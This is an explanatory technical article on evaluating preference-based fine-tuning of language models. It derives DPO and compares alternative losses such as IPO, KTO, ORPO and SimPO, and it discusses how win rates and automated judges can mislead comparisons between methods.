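# Evaluating preference-based fine-tuning of language models with win rates and automated judges

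## Preference pairs, training losses and win rates

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. A person or another model marks one answer in each pair as better, and training makes answers like that one more probable. Researchers have published more than twenty variants of the best-known formula for this training step. As evidence that a new variant improves on an old one, they usually report a win rate, which is the share of prompts on which another language model prefers the answer from the model trained with the new variant.

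### What the model trains on

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. For example, the prompt might ask how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. The chosen answer gives three short steps, while the rejected one digresses into the history of Burgundy. The label records only which answer was preferred, not how strongly or why.

In early datasets, people chose the preferred answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the method that most later work takes as its baseline, used a public set of 170,000 dialogues from the AI company Anthropic, each ending in two answers and a human's choice between them. In newer datasets, the "preferred" answer is often one that a model judged better, or just one that a larger model wrote. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the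 report on a family of fully open models, describes preference data for 200,000 prompts in which every chosen answer came from the model Qwen3 32B and every rejected answer from Qwen3 0.6B, which is about a fiftieth of the size. Nobody compared the answers; the builders assumed that the larger model writes better ones. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a second Olmo 3 mix contains 125,000 pairs from the same size heuristic, 125,000 pairs that a GPT model judged, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations.

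Preference pairs enter late in a model's training. A pretrained model only continues text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", first with George W. Bush and then with text about an executive order, internet gambling rules and a convention on plant varieties. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on prompts with example answers, and the resulting SFT model answers questions in the expected format. Preference training usually starts from the SFT model. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capability. Many recipes then add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 went through all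 three stages in this order, and Ettinger and colleagues report gains at each.

In the same project, the contrast between paired answers provided a useful training signal that the chosen answers alone did not. Further supervised training on Qwen3 32B's answers made the Olmo SFT model worse, but training on pairs with those answers as chosen and the small model's answers as rejected improved it.

### From preferences to a reward

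To turn comparisons into a quantity that training can maximise, most methods assume that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also underlies chess ratings, then links rewards to choices:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding the same constant to both rewards does not change it.

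This is a strong assumption because it limits which preferences the model can represent. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, point out that if people prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7, the model forces the probability of preferring A to C to be about 0.778. Real preferences may not match that figure. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards can fit their preferences.

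The older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Engineers first fit a separate reward model to the pairs. They then train the language model $\pi$ to maximise reward minus a penalty:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ over answers that the trained model writes; it is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those in its training data, and without a penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-reward answers. The procedure works, but it requires several models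 and freshly sampled answers throughout training.

### Deriving DPO in four steps

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same objective and ends with a loss that needs no reward model and no sampling.

Step one finds the best possible policy in closed form. Because the KL term is itself an average over the model's own answers, it merges with the reward term, and the whole objective for a prompt becomes $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x)$, where

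$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Only the first term depends on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Its probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, so computing it is infeasible.

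Step two solves the same equation for the reward. Let $g(y) = \log \pi^*(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ stand for how much more log-probability the optimal policy gives an answer than the reference model does. Then

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, g(y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Step three subtracts the reward of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so both carry the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and it cancels:

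$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\,\big[g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big]$$

Step four puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula, replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and asks for the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. That is ordinary logistic regression. Write ρ for the bracket, now computed with $\pi_\theta$, and the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta\rho)$$

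A training step needs only four log-probabilities, one for each of the two answers under each of the two models. Other losses apply a different function to the same product βρ, as Tang, Guo and colleagues describe in *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024).

DPO is an offline method, meaning it trains on a fixed set of pairs and generates no new answers during training. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published post-training recipe, instead uses reinforcement learning against a reward model, so that the reward applies to answers the model being trained has just written.

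### Reading β and ρ

The log-ratio margin ρ measures how much more training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model. Suppose the chosen answer has log-probability −40 under the trained model and −42 under the reference model, a rise of 2. The rejected answer has −55 and −54, a fall of 1. Then ρ = 2 − (−1) = 3, so the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one have grown by a factor of $e^3$, about 20.

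At the start of training the two models are identical, so the margin ρ is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. With β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, a margin of 3 gives σ(0.3) = 0.57 and a loss of 0.55. With β = 0.5, which they used for summarisation, the same margin gives σ(1.5) = 0.82 and a loss of 0.20. The model and the pair are the same in both cases, so a lower loss at a different β does not indicate a better model.

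β affects both how far the optimal model lies from the reference, which is the textbook interpretation, and how large each training update is. Step three implies that if the true reward gap between two answers is 1, the optimal margin is 1/β, or 10 when β is 0.1 but only 2 when β is 0.5. A smaller β should therefore let the model move further from the reference. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that a smaller β also shrinks every update, because the slope of the loss with respect to ρ is −βσ(−βρ), which starts at −β/2. Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the public dataset HelpSteer3 at a fixed learning rate, Kruzhilov measured the largest KL divergence at β = 0.002 (0.83 per token), a smaller one at 0.01 (0.54), and hardly any movement at values below 0.002. These values are far below the usual 0.1, and the runs used plain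 gradient descent; the adaptive optimisers in common use hide part of the effect. Even so, changing β without retuning the learning rate changes both the optimal margin and the size of the updates.

The factor σ(−βρ) in that slope is large for pairs on which ρ is negative and shrinks as ρ increases, so training concentrates on the pairs where the model, compared with the reference model, has shifted least towards the chosen answer. Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowering that of the rejected one without this weighting. On summarisation, the resulting model mostly repeated the word "when".

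The margin ρ is measured relative to the reference model. In the worked example, the reference model already favoured the chosen answer, −42 against −54. Had it favoured the rejected answer by the same 12 units, a margin of 3 would have given the same loss, but the trained model would still have favoured the rejected answer by 9 units. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on such cases to argue that DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective only if the reference model is not too far wrong.

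That conclusion seems too strong. The cancellation in step three holds whichever answer $\pi^*$ favours, and Tang and colleagues prove, without any such condition, that the offline loss and the two-stage route share the same optimum. Under Yang and colleagues' own formula, the RLHF optimum can also make the rejected answer more likely than the chosen one. Yang and colleagues are still right on the narrower point that a falling DPO loss does not guarantee that the model has become more likely to write the chosen answer than the rejected one.

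### Win rate, judge and opponent

A falling loss doesn't guarantee better answers in use. Zhang and Ranganath show that DPO's loss can improve while its win rate gets worse, partly because the loss depends on a fixed set of answers that the trained model may rarely write. Checking whether answers have improved therefore requires looking at what the model does write.

A win rate does this by comparison. The tested model answers a set of prompts, another model (the opponent) answers the same prompts, and a judge says for each prompt which answer is better. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the tested model's answer wins, with ties counting as half. With 52 wins, 40 losses and 8 ties on 100 prompts, it is 56%. In symbols, for a tested model π and an opponent μ,

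$$W = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\;b\sim\mu}\big[P(a \text{ preferred to } b \mid x)\big]$$

The opponent can be a model or a set of human-written answers. The definition doesn't use rewards, so it still applies when the Bradley–Terry model fails, as *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) points out. A variant, the length-controlled win rate, adjusts for differences in length between the two answers.

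Zhang and Ranganath prove that an evaluation must be a win rate, up to an increasing rescaling of the preference probabilities, if it is to be consistent with both the preferences and how often each answer occurs. The theorem assumes that the prompts, the opponent and the source of the preferences are already fixed, but an evaluator has to choose all three.

The preferences now usually come from a judge, meaning here a language model prompted to say which of two answers is better, or to score them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) made the early case for this method, reporting that strong models of the day agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare machine summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones, presented in random order. Summaries from DPO won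 61% of the time, and those from PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning method, won 57%.

### "Our method beats DPO by 6 points"

This sentence can mean either that the new method won 56% of direct comparisons with a DPO model, or that both models faced a third opponent and the new method's win rate was 6 points higher. Either way, the loss is only one possible cause of the difference, and present evidence makes it a weak candidate. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained 20 DPO variants at 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs each, and found none significantly better than plain DPO. It estimates the effect of the loss at about 1 percentage point, against about 50 for model size. With five runs and a strict significance threshold, the study could well have missed a real gain of 1 point, but it would be less likely to miss a gain of 6.

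When two training losses are compared, the data may differ between them or suit one of them better. With the loss held fixed, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that an Olmo 3 model agreed sycophantically with users less often after training on the GPT-judged pairs alone than after training on the large-versus-small-model pairs alone. Differences in tuning may also affect the comparison. Mahadik, Golebiowski and Salinas (2026) report in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* that the best learning rate changes with model size and that good settings do not carry over between datasets. A DPO baseline that uses another paper's settings may therefore be badly trained.

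Choices made at evaluation can also change win rates considerably, as the original DPO experiments show. Against human-written summaries, the DPO summariser won 61% of the time on Reddit posts but 36% on news articles. Against PPO on Reddit posts, it won 54% of the time, at a slightly different sampling temperature. For that comparison, the judge was instructed to consider concision as well as coverage. With a simpler prompt, the same judge favoured PPO, giving DPO a 47% win rate, while human raters gave DPO 58%.

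Newer judges still have this problem. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compared GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and found that the raw verdicts gave biased win rates. With several judges, the raw verdicts could even misrank models.

Finally, a win rate can differ from 50% by chance. On 200 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a direct win rate of 56% is less than two standard errors from a tie.

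## Taking a loss function from another field

DPO's derivation ends with a logistic regression that predicts which of two answers a person chose. Statistics and machine learning have other loss functions for predicting a choice between two options, some of them decades older than language models, and any of them can replace the logistic loss. Many published DPO variants were created by making this substitution or can be described that way in hindsight. Others borrow from less closely related work, such as a psychological theory of gambling, and change both what the loss measures and the shape of its curve.

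### The recipe

Tang and colleagues describe the general method. A binary classifier computes a score from features and predicts the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Counting its mistakes gives a loss that jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else, so gradient descent can't minimise it. Practitioners instead multiply the score by the true label and minimise a smoother function $f$ of the product, where $f$ is large when the score has the wrong sign.

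For preferences, the features are the two answers, the label records which one the rater chose, and the score is the difference between their rewards. The loss for a pair is then $f\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$. DPO's derivation showed that for the optimal policy this difference equals βρ, so the recipe puts βρ where the classifier's score stood:

$$\mathcal{L} = f(\beta\rho)$$

The function must slope downwards at zero, since otherwise the first update would not raise the margin. If it is also smooth and convex, a classical result called Bayes consistency implies that, with unlimited data, a model that can score every pair separately will predict the majority's choice in each. Such losses therefore favour the same answer in each pair but differ in how large a margin they require. Tang and colleagues only conjecture that this result extends to models that give each answer a single reward,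 as DPO does.

With $z=\beta\rho$, their list looks like this:

| Loss | $f(z)$ | Earlier use | Preference method | $f(0.3)$ | Slope at $z=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-z})$ | logistic regression | DPO | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Hinge | $\max(0,1-z)$ | support vector machines | SLiC | 0.70 | 0 |
| Squared | $(z-1)^2$ | least-squares regression | IPO | 0.49 | +4 |
| Exponential | $e^{-z}$ | AdaBoost | none listed | 0.74 | −0.05 |
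| Truncated quadratic | $\max(0,1-z)^2$ | classification theory | none listed | 0.49 | 0 |
| Savage | $1/(1+e^{z})^2$ | boosting with noisy labels | none listed | 0.18 | −0.004 |

The value $z=0.3$ belongs to the pair worked through earlier, with ρ = 3 and β = 0.1. The losses in that column are on different scales, so 0.49 is not "better" than 0.55, and training depends on their slopes instead. At $z=0.3$ all six slopes are negative, so every loss would widen the margin further. At $z=3$, which means ρ = 30, the logistic loss still widens the margin, but its slope is about a ninth as steep as at 0.3. The hinge loss is flat there, so the pair has no effect on training. The squared loss slopes upwards, so training reduces the margin towards $z=1$, or ρ = 10.

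The losses differ even more on pairs that the model gets badly wrong. At $z=-3$ the slope is about −1 for the logistic and hinge losses, −8 for the squared loss, −20 for the exponential loss and −0.09 for the Savage loss. If the label on such a pair is a mistake, the exponential loss spends twenty times as much effort on it as the logistic one, while the Savage loss almost ignores it. (Tang and colleagues describe their family as convex. The Savage loss isn't, and its flattening on the left is where its robustness comes from.)

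Researchers have also let programs search for $f$, but the recipe needs nothing more than a list of known losses.

### SLiC and IPO as first published

The versions of SLiC and IPO in the table differ from the originals, and anyone who reimplements them as baselines needs to know how.

SLiC stands for sequence likelihood calibration. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, trained on human preferences with the loss

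$$\max\big(0,\ \delta-\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)+\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big)\;-\;\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{ref}}|x)$$

The original loss uses no reference model. Its second term is ordinary supervised training on a target answer $y_{\text{ref}}$, which keeps the model near its starting point without a second copy of it in memory. The recipe's version drops that term and measures the margin relative to the reference model. In the worked pair, the chosen answer had log-probability −42 and the rejected one −54 before training began. With δ = 1, the value Zhao and colleagues used, the original hinge is already zero at this gap of 12, so the model would never train on this pair. With β = 0.1, the recipe's version starts at ρ = 0 and trains the model to widen the gap until ρ reaches 10. On a pair that the model initially ranks incorrectly, the original hinge stays active until the ranking is correct,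 but the recipe's version may not.

IPO, identity preference optimisation, came out of a broader objective. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, maximise the average of $\Psi(p)$ minus τ times the KL divergence, where $p$ is the probability that people prefer the model's answer to one from the data and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, choosing $\Psi(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ gives back RLHF and DPO. That function climbs to infinity as $p$ approaches 1, so a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 counts for more than a rise from 0.50 to 0.60. IPO sets $\Psi(p)=p$ instead, and the loss becomes

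$$\Big(\rho-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

With τ = 0.1, the target margin is 5. Tang and colleagues' version, $(\beta\rho-1)^2$, has a target margin of 10 at β = 0.1. A setting of τ = 0.1 therefore corresponds to β = 0.2, and copying the value unchanged from one paper to the other changes the target.

The size of the updates also differs. At the start of training, the slope of the loss with respect to ρ is −2β in Tang and colleagues' form. It is −1 in Azar and colleagues' algorithm, which multiplies the square by τ, and −1/τ in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), which omits that factor. With β or τ set to 0.1, the slopes are −0.2, −1 and −10. The learning rate needs retuning for each form, as it does when β changes in DPO.

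### Transfers that change more than the curve

*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) sorts these methods by three choices: the curve $f$, the base policy whose log-probabilities the loss subtracts (the reference model in DPO, none in SLiC), and any extra term, such as SLiC's supervised one. Several well-known methods change two of these at once or alter the score.

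KTO, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, does without pairs. Its source is prospect theory, an account of how people value uncertain outcomes: they judge an outcome as a gain or loss from some reference point, care less about each further gain, and mind a loss more than an equal gain. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, treat the log-ratio of a single answer, $g(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, as the outcome. The loss is

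$$\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(g(y)-z_0)\big)\big]\ \text{ if } y \text{ is desirable},\qquad \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-g(y))\big)\big]\ \text{ if it is undesirable}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model. Sampling to measure it would be slow, so the implementation estimates it by pairing each prompt in a batch with an answer to a different prompt, averaging the log-ratios, and replacing a negative result with zero.

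Ethayarajh and colleagues' loss keeps only a reference point and an S-shaped curve from prospect theory. They replaced the theory's power function with σ because the exponent made training unstable. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, for desirable and undesirable answers, represent loss aversion, but both default to 1, which removes it. For unbalanced data, the recommended weights put at least as much total weight on desirable answers as on undesirable ones.

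KTO's practical advantage is that it needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. When Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable answers for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 to compensate, KTO still beat DPO trained on the full set of pairs.

On paired data with both weights at 1, KTO starts out much like DPO. While the log-ratios are small, the losses on the chosen and rejected answers sum to roughly $1-\beta\rho/4$, and $z_0$ cancels. Training therefore raises the same margin as DPO, but with half the slope, which is consistent with Ethayarajh and colleagues' finding that KTO's best learning rate is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's. Later in training the methods differ, because KTO's loss flattens at both ends and an answer whose log-ratio strongly contradicts its label has little effect. This reduces the harm from wrong labels, but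 it also slows learning from correctly labeled answers that are hard to learn.

A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the preference dataset UltraFeedback scored 53.5% on the school-mathematics benchmark GSM8K with KTO and 40.0% with DPO. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced KTO's curve with −log σ, which DPO uses, the score fell to 42.5%. This drop is weaker evidence that the curve matters than it appears, because −log σ is twice as steep at zero, so the swap also doubles the first updates if β and the learning rate are unchanged.

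ORPO, which Hong and colleagues proposed in 2024, borrows the odds ratio, a standard measure in medical statistics. An event with probability $p$ has odds $p/(1-p)$. For each answer ORPO takes $p$ to be the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and minimises

$$-\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)\;-\;\lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w|x)}{\text{odds}(y_l|x)}\Big)$$

where the first term, usually averaged over tokens, is the supervised fine-tuning loss. The method needs no reference model and merges supervised and preference training into one stage. Suppose the chosen answer in the worked pair has 20 tokens and the rejected one 25. Their average log-probabilities per token are −40/20 = −2 and −55/25 = −2.2, and the log odds ratio comes to 0.23. The plain difference is 0.20. When tokens are individually improbable, odds and probabilities nearly coincide, and the borrowed statistic changes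 little; what distinguishes ORPO from DPO on such a pair is the length averaging, the missing reference model and the supervised term. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' comparison it scored 36.5% on GSM8K with λ = 0.1, below the SFT model's 39.0%.

SimPO, from Meng and colleagues (2024), also averages over length and drops the reference model, but keeps β and adds a target margin γ:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta a_w-\beta a_l-\gamma\big)$$

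Here $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected answers, meaning each answer's total log-probability divided by its number of tokens, $|y|$. Without a reference model, the averaging is hard to avoid because every extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability, so a raw comparison favours short answers. DPO removes most of that effect by subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities. For the worked pair with β = 2 and γ = 1, the bracket is 2 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.6 and the loss is 1.04. The loss falls below log 2 only when the per-token gap exceeds γ/β, which is 0.5 here.

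SimPO uses a constant, γ, where a length-averaged DPO would use the reference model's per-token log-probability gap between the two answers, multiplied by β. That gap varies from pair to pair. Agarwal and colleagues found that leaving out the reference model made a summarisation model slightly but consistently worse. However, SimPO's published scores are higher than DPO's.

### A transfer from 2026

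The squared loss has since moved on to SimPO's margin. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, wanted to avoid tuning β and γ together. In one of their tests, on pairs of similar quality, lowering γ from 6 to 1 raised SimPO's win rate from 3% to 49%. With $a_w$ and $a_l$ again standing for the average log-probabilities per token, their loss is

$$\text{LeakyReLU}(\xi-m)^2,\qquad m=\frac{a_w-a_l}{|a_w+a_l|}$$

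LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones almost to zero, so pairs that have passed the target ξ contribute little to training. The ratio $m$ always lies between −1 and 1, and β cancels out of it. In the worked pair, $m$ is 0.2/4.2, about 0.05. To set ξ, Fan and colleagues compute $m$ for every training pair under the initial model and take a percentile of the results. They use the 95th percentile for pairs built with a strong reward model and the 99.9th for pairs built with a weaker one. One of their datasets gave ξ = 0.35, at which the rejected answer's log-probability per token is about twice as negative as the chosen one's.

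Fan and colleagues justify the squared loss by citing IPO for the claim that switching to it leaves the optimum unchanged, but IPO's analysis implies that the optimum does change. On a single labelled pair, the logistic loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas the squared loss is smallest when the margin equals the target.

The reported gains over SimPO are 1.9 to 3.3 points of length-controlled win rate in four training setups built on models from 2023 and 2024, with GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and opponent. In an ablation on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the model reached 57.5% with LeakyReLU and 57.2% with plain ReLU, which turns the loss into the truncated quadratic from Tang and colleagues' list. With neither, it scored 21.7%, below the 24.0% it scored before preference training. Fan and colleagues attribute this drop to the squared loss pulling good margins back to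 the target. That is probably not the whole explanation, because about 95% of the pairs start below the target, where all three versions give the same gradient, and IPO, which also pulls margins back, reached 40.6% in the same comparison.

Other recent papers also borrow from other fields. *RePO* (2025) uses a ReLU, which is in effect the hinge loss again. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) borrows the idea of regret. Its method is also abbreviated RePO, so "RePO" in a table may refer to either method.

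### Replacing the KL penalty

One can also leave $f$ alone and change the penalty in the RLHF objective. Let $u(y)=\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, and penalise the average of $h(u)$ over the reference model's answers, where $h$ is convex and $h(1)=0$. KL is the case $h(u)=u\log u$. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,h'(u(y))+\text{a constant for each prompt}$$

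The constant cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's, just as $\log Z(x)$ did in DPO, and the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h'(u(y_w))-\beta\,h'(u(y_l))\big)$$

For KL, $h'(u)=\log u+1$, which gives DPO. Wang and colleagues worked out the general case in 2023 and called it f-DPO. The derivation is valid only if the optimal policy gives every answer nonzero probability. KL ensures this because $\log u$ goes to negative infinity as $u$ approaches zero.

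Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL regularization is too weak to stop a model from exploiting errors in its preference data. Their method, χPO, adds a χ² divergence, which amounts to replacing $\log u$ with $\log u+u$ in DPO's loss. Suppose training makes an answer a thousand times more likely, so $u = 1000$. At β = 0.1, the answer's implied reward under DPO is 0.1 × 6.9 = 0.69 relative to the prompt's constant, while under χPO it is about 100. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, no answer can justify that large an increase in probability under χPO, but a modest estimation error can produce one under DPO. They prove that χPO does well if the data cover one good policy, even if the data don't cover every policy the model might adopt.

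However, $u$ is the ratio for a whole answer, so small changes per token can make it very large. If the average log-probability per token rises by only 0.05 over a 200-token answer, the total rises by 10 and $u$ is about 22,000. The added term is then much larger than the logarithm, so a β chosen for DPO is unlikely to suit χPO. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends the method to labels with noise added for privacy and labels that someone has corrupted.

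### What the equivalence theorem covers

Papers that propose such losses often argue that minimising the new loss gives the same policy as RLHF. Tang and colleagues prove more generally that, for any $f$, the policy that minimises $f(\beta\rho)$ is the one obtained by fitting a reward model with the same $f$ and then solving the KL-penalised objective exactly. The proof is by substitution. Each policy corresponds to one reward function, up to a constant for each prompt, so searching over policies is equivalent to searching over rewards.

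The theorem equates the two routes only when both use the same $f$, and different choices of $f$ can lead to different margins. Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. The average loss over raters is smallest at βρ = 1.39 for the logistic loss, 0.60 for the squared, 0.69 for the exponential and 1 for the hinge. At β = 0.1, the corresponding margins ρ are 13.9, 6, 6.9 and 10. If only 60% prefer A, the logistic optimum drops to 0.41 and the squared one to 0.20, but the hinge optimum stays at 1 because it depends only on which answer the majority prefers, not on the size of the majority.

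Finite data cause a further problem because most datasets hold a single label per pair, which makes every pair look unanimous. Azar and colleagues point out that for a unanimous pair, the logistic loss is lowest when the rejected answer has zero probability, whatever the value of β. Suppose there are two possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and all raters prefer the first. DPO's optimum gives the first answer a probability of 1 for any β. IPO's gives it 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.993 at τ = 0.1, so τ still controls how far the model moves from the reference. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF avoids the problem in practice because engineers never fit the reward model perfectly. Real DPO runs also stop long before the optimum. The experiments by Azar and colleagues used problems with three or four possible answers and no language models, so they demonstrate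 the mechanism but not how much it matters in ordinary training.

The dataset also leaves out nearly every answer the model could write. An example adapted from Azar and colleagues' appendix has three possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, and preference pairs that involve only the first two. Suppose the loss is smallest when the first answer is twice as likely as the second. Then a policy with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) minimises the loss, but so does one with probabilities (0.02, 0.01, 0.97), which almost always gives an answer that no rater has seen. Only one of the policies that minimise the loss is the RLHF policy.

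Theorems about minimisers also leave open what happens before training reaches the minimum. Zhang and Ranganath showed that DPO's loss can fall while its win rate gets worse. Agarwal and colleagues do bound the distance between a nearly optimal policy and the best one, but the bound requires the training answers to cover what the best policy would write, and it loosens as $f$ becomes less curved. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) separates the choice of $f$ from a more basic limit, discussed earlier for the Bradley–Terry model, which is that a difference of two scores cannot fit circular preferences.

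### The penalty that offline losses impose

RLHF contains an explicit KL penalty. An offline loss has only β and the shape of $f$ to keep the model near the reference. Tang and colleagues examine how this works by expanding the loss around the start of training, where ρ is small:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(\beta\rho)]\approx f(0)+f'(0)\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\rho]+\tfrac{1}{2}f''(0)\,\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]$$

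Since $f'(0)$ is negative, the middle term rewards larger margins, while the last term penalises them and acts as the regulariser. Both terms are averaged over pairs in the dataset. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the KL divergence has the same form as that of $\frac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]$, but with both answers sampled from the model being trained. The offline penalty therefore measures how far the model has moved on the answers in the dataset, whereas KL measures how far it has moved on the answers it now generates.

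In the three-answer example, both policies have ρ = log 2 on the observed pair, so any offline loss is the same for both, but their KL divergences from the reference model are 0.20 and 0.94.

Tang and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models they trained to summarise. At large β the two penalties rose and fell together. At small β the model moved further from the reference and the penalties were less closely related. Since training always begins at the reference model, where both penalties are zero, an offline loss can keep KL low for a while, but β does not directly set the KL.

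The expansion also shows how to convert β from one loss to another. Early in training, any smooth $f$ behaves like the squared loss with β multiplied by $f''(0)/|f'(0)|$. For the logistic loss this factor is one half, so DPO at β = 0.2 initially regularises like Tang and colleagues' form of IPO at 0.1. The expansion doesn't apply to the hinge loss, which has no curvature at zero and restrains training only where it goes flat.

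### How much the curve matters once β is tuned

To compare the six losses, Tang and colleagues needed a setting where they knew the true preferences. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on human comparisons of summaries, relabelled the whole dataset with it, and treated its output as correct. They then trained small T5 models with each loss over a range of β values and two learning rates. They saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps up to 20,000 and measured each checkpoint's win rate against a strong fixed opponent on 256 prompts.

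For every loss, the win rate first rose as the model moved away from its starting point and then fell, as usually happens when a model over-optimises an imperfect target. The six curves of win rate against KL divergence largely overlapped, with similar peak win rates at similar divergences. The peak occurred at a β of about 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and around 10 for most of the others. The exchange rate predicts only a twofold difference in β between the squared and logistic losses, and no difference between the squared and exponential losses, so the shape of the loss functions far from zero must matter too.

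A second experiment used the original human labels, 2,000 summaries, and Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. The losses' best results were again similar, at β between 0.1 and 1, and the losses were close to even when compared directly at β = 0.1.

A win rate on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the first experiment could not distinguish losses whose win rates differ by a point or two. It also covered only one task and used models that are tiny by present standards. Still, its result agrees with the later comparison of DPO variants in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*.

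Agarwal and colleagues report the opposite result, also on summarisation, with the squared loss beating the logistic loss. They attribute this to curvature. The logistic loss has a second derivative of 0.25 at $z=0$ and only 0.05 at $z=3$, while the squared loss has 2 everywhere, so a nearly minimal squared loss constrains the margins more tightly. Their theory assumes that preference probabilities follow the form implied by each loss. For the squared loss, this means the probability rises linearly with the reward difference, which they concede is less realistic than Bradley–Terry. In Fan and colleagues' table, the order is mostly reversed. IPO trails DPO by 4 to 11 points in three setups and leads by 2 in the fourth.

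The squared loss wins in one study and loses in another, as one would expect if β, the learning rate and the data account for more of the difference than the shape of the loss curve does. The squared loss would probably have looked like a poor choice if Tang and colleagues had run their first experiment only at β = 10, and like a good one if they had run it only at β = 1.

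## Searching for losses in cheaper settings

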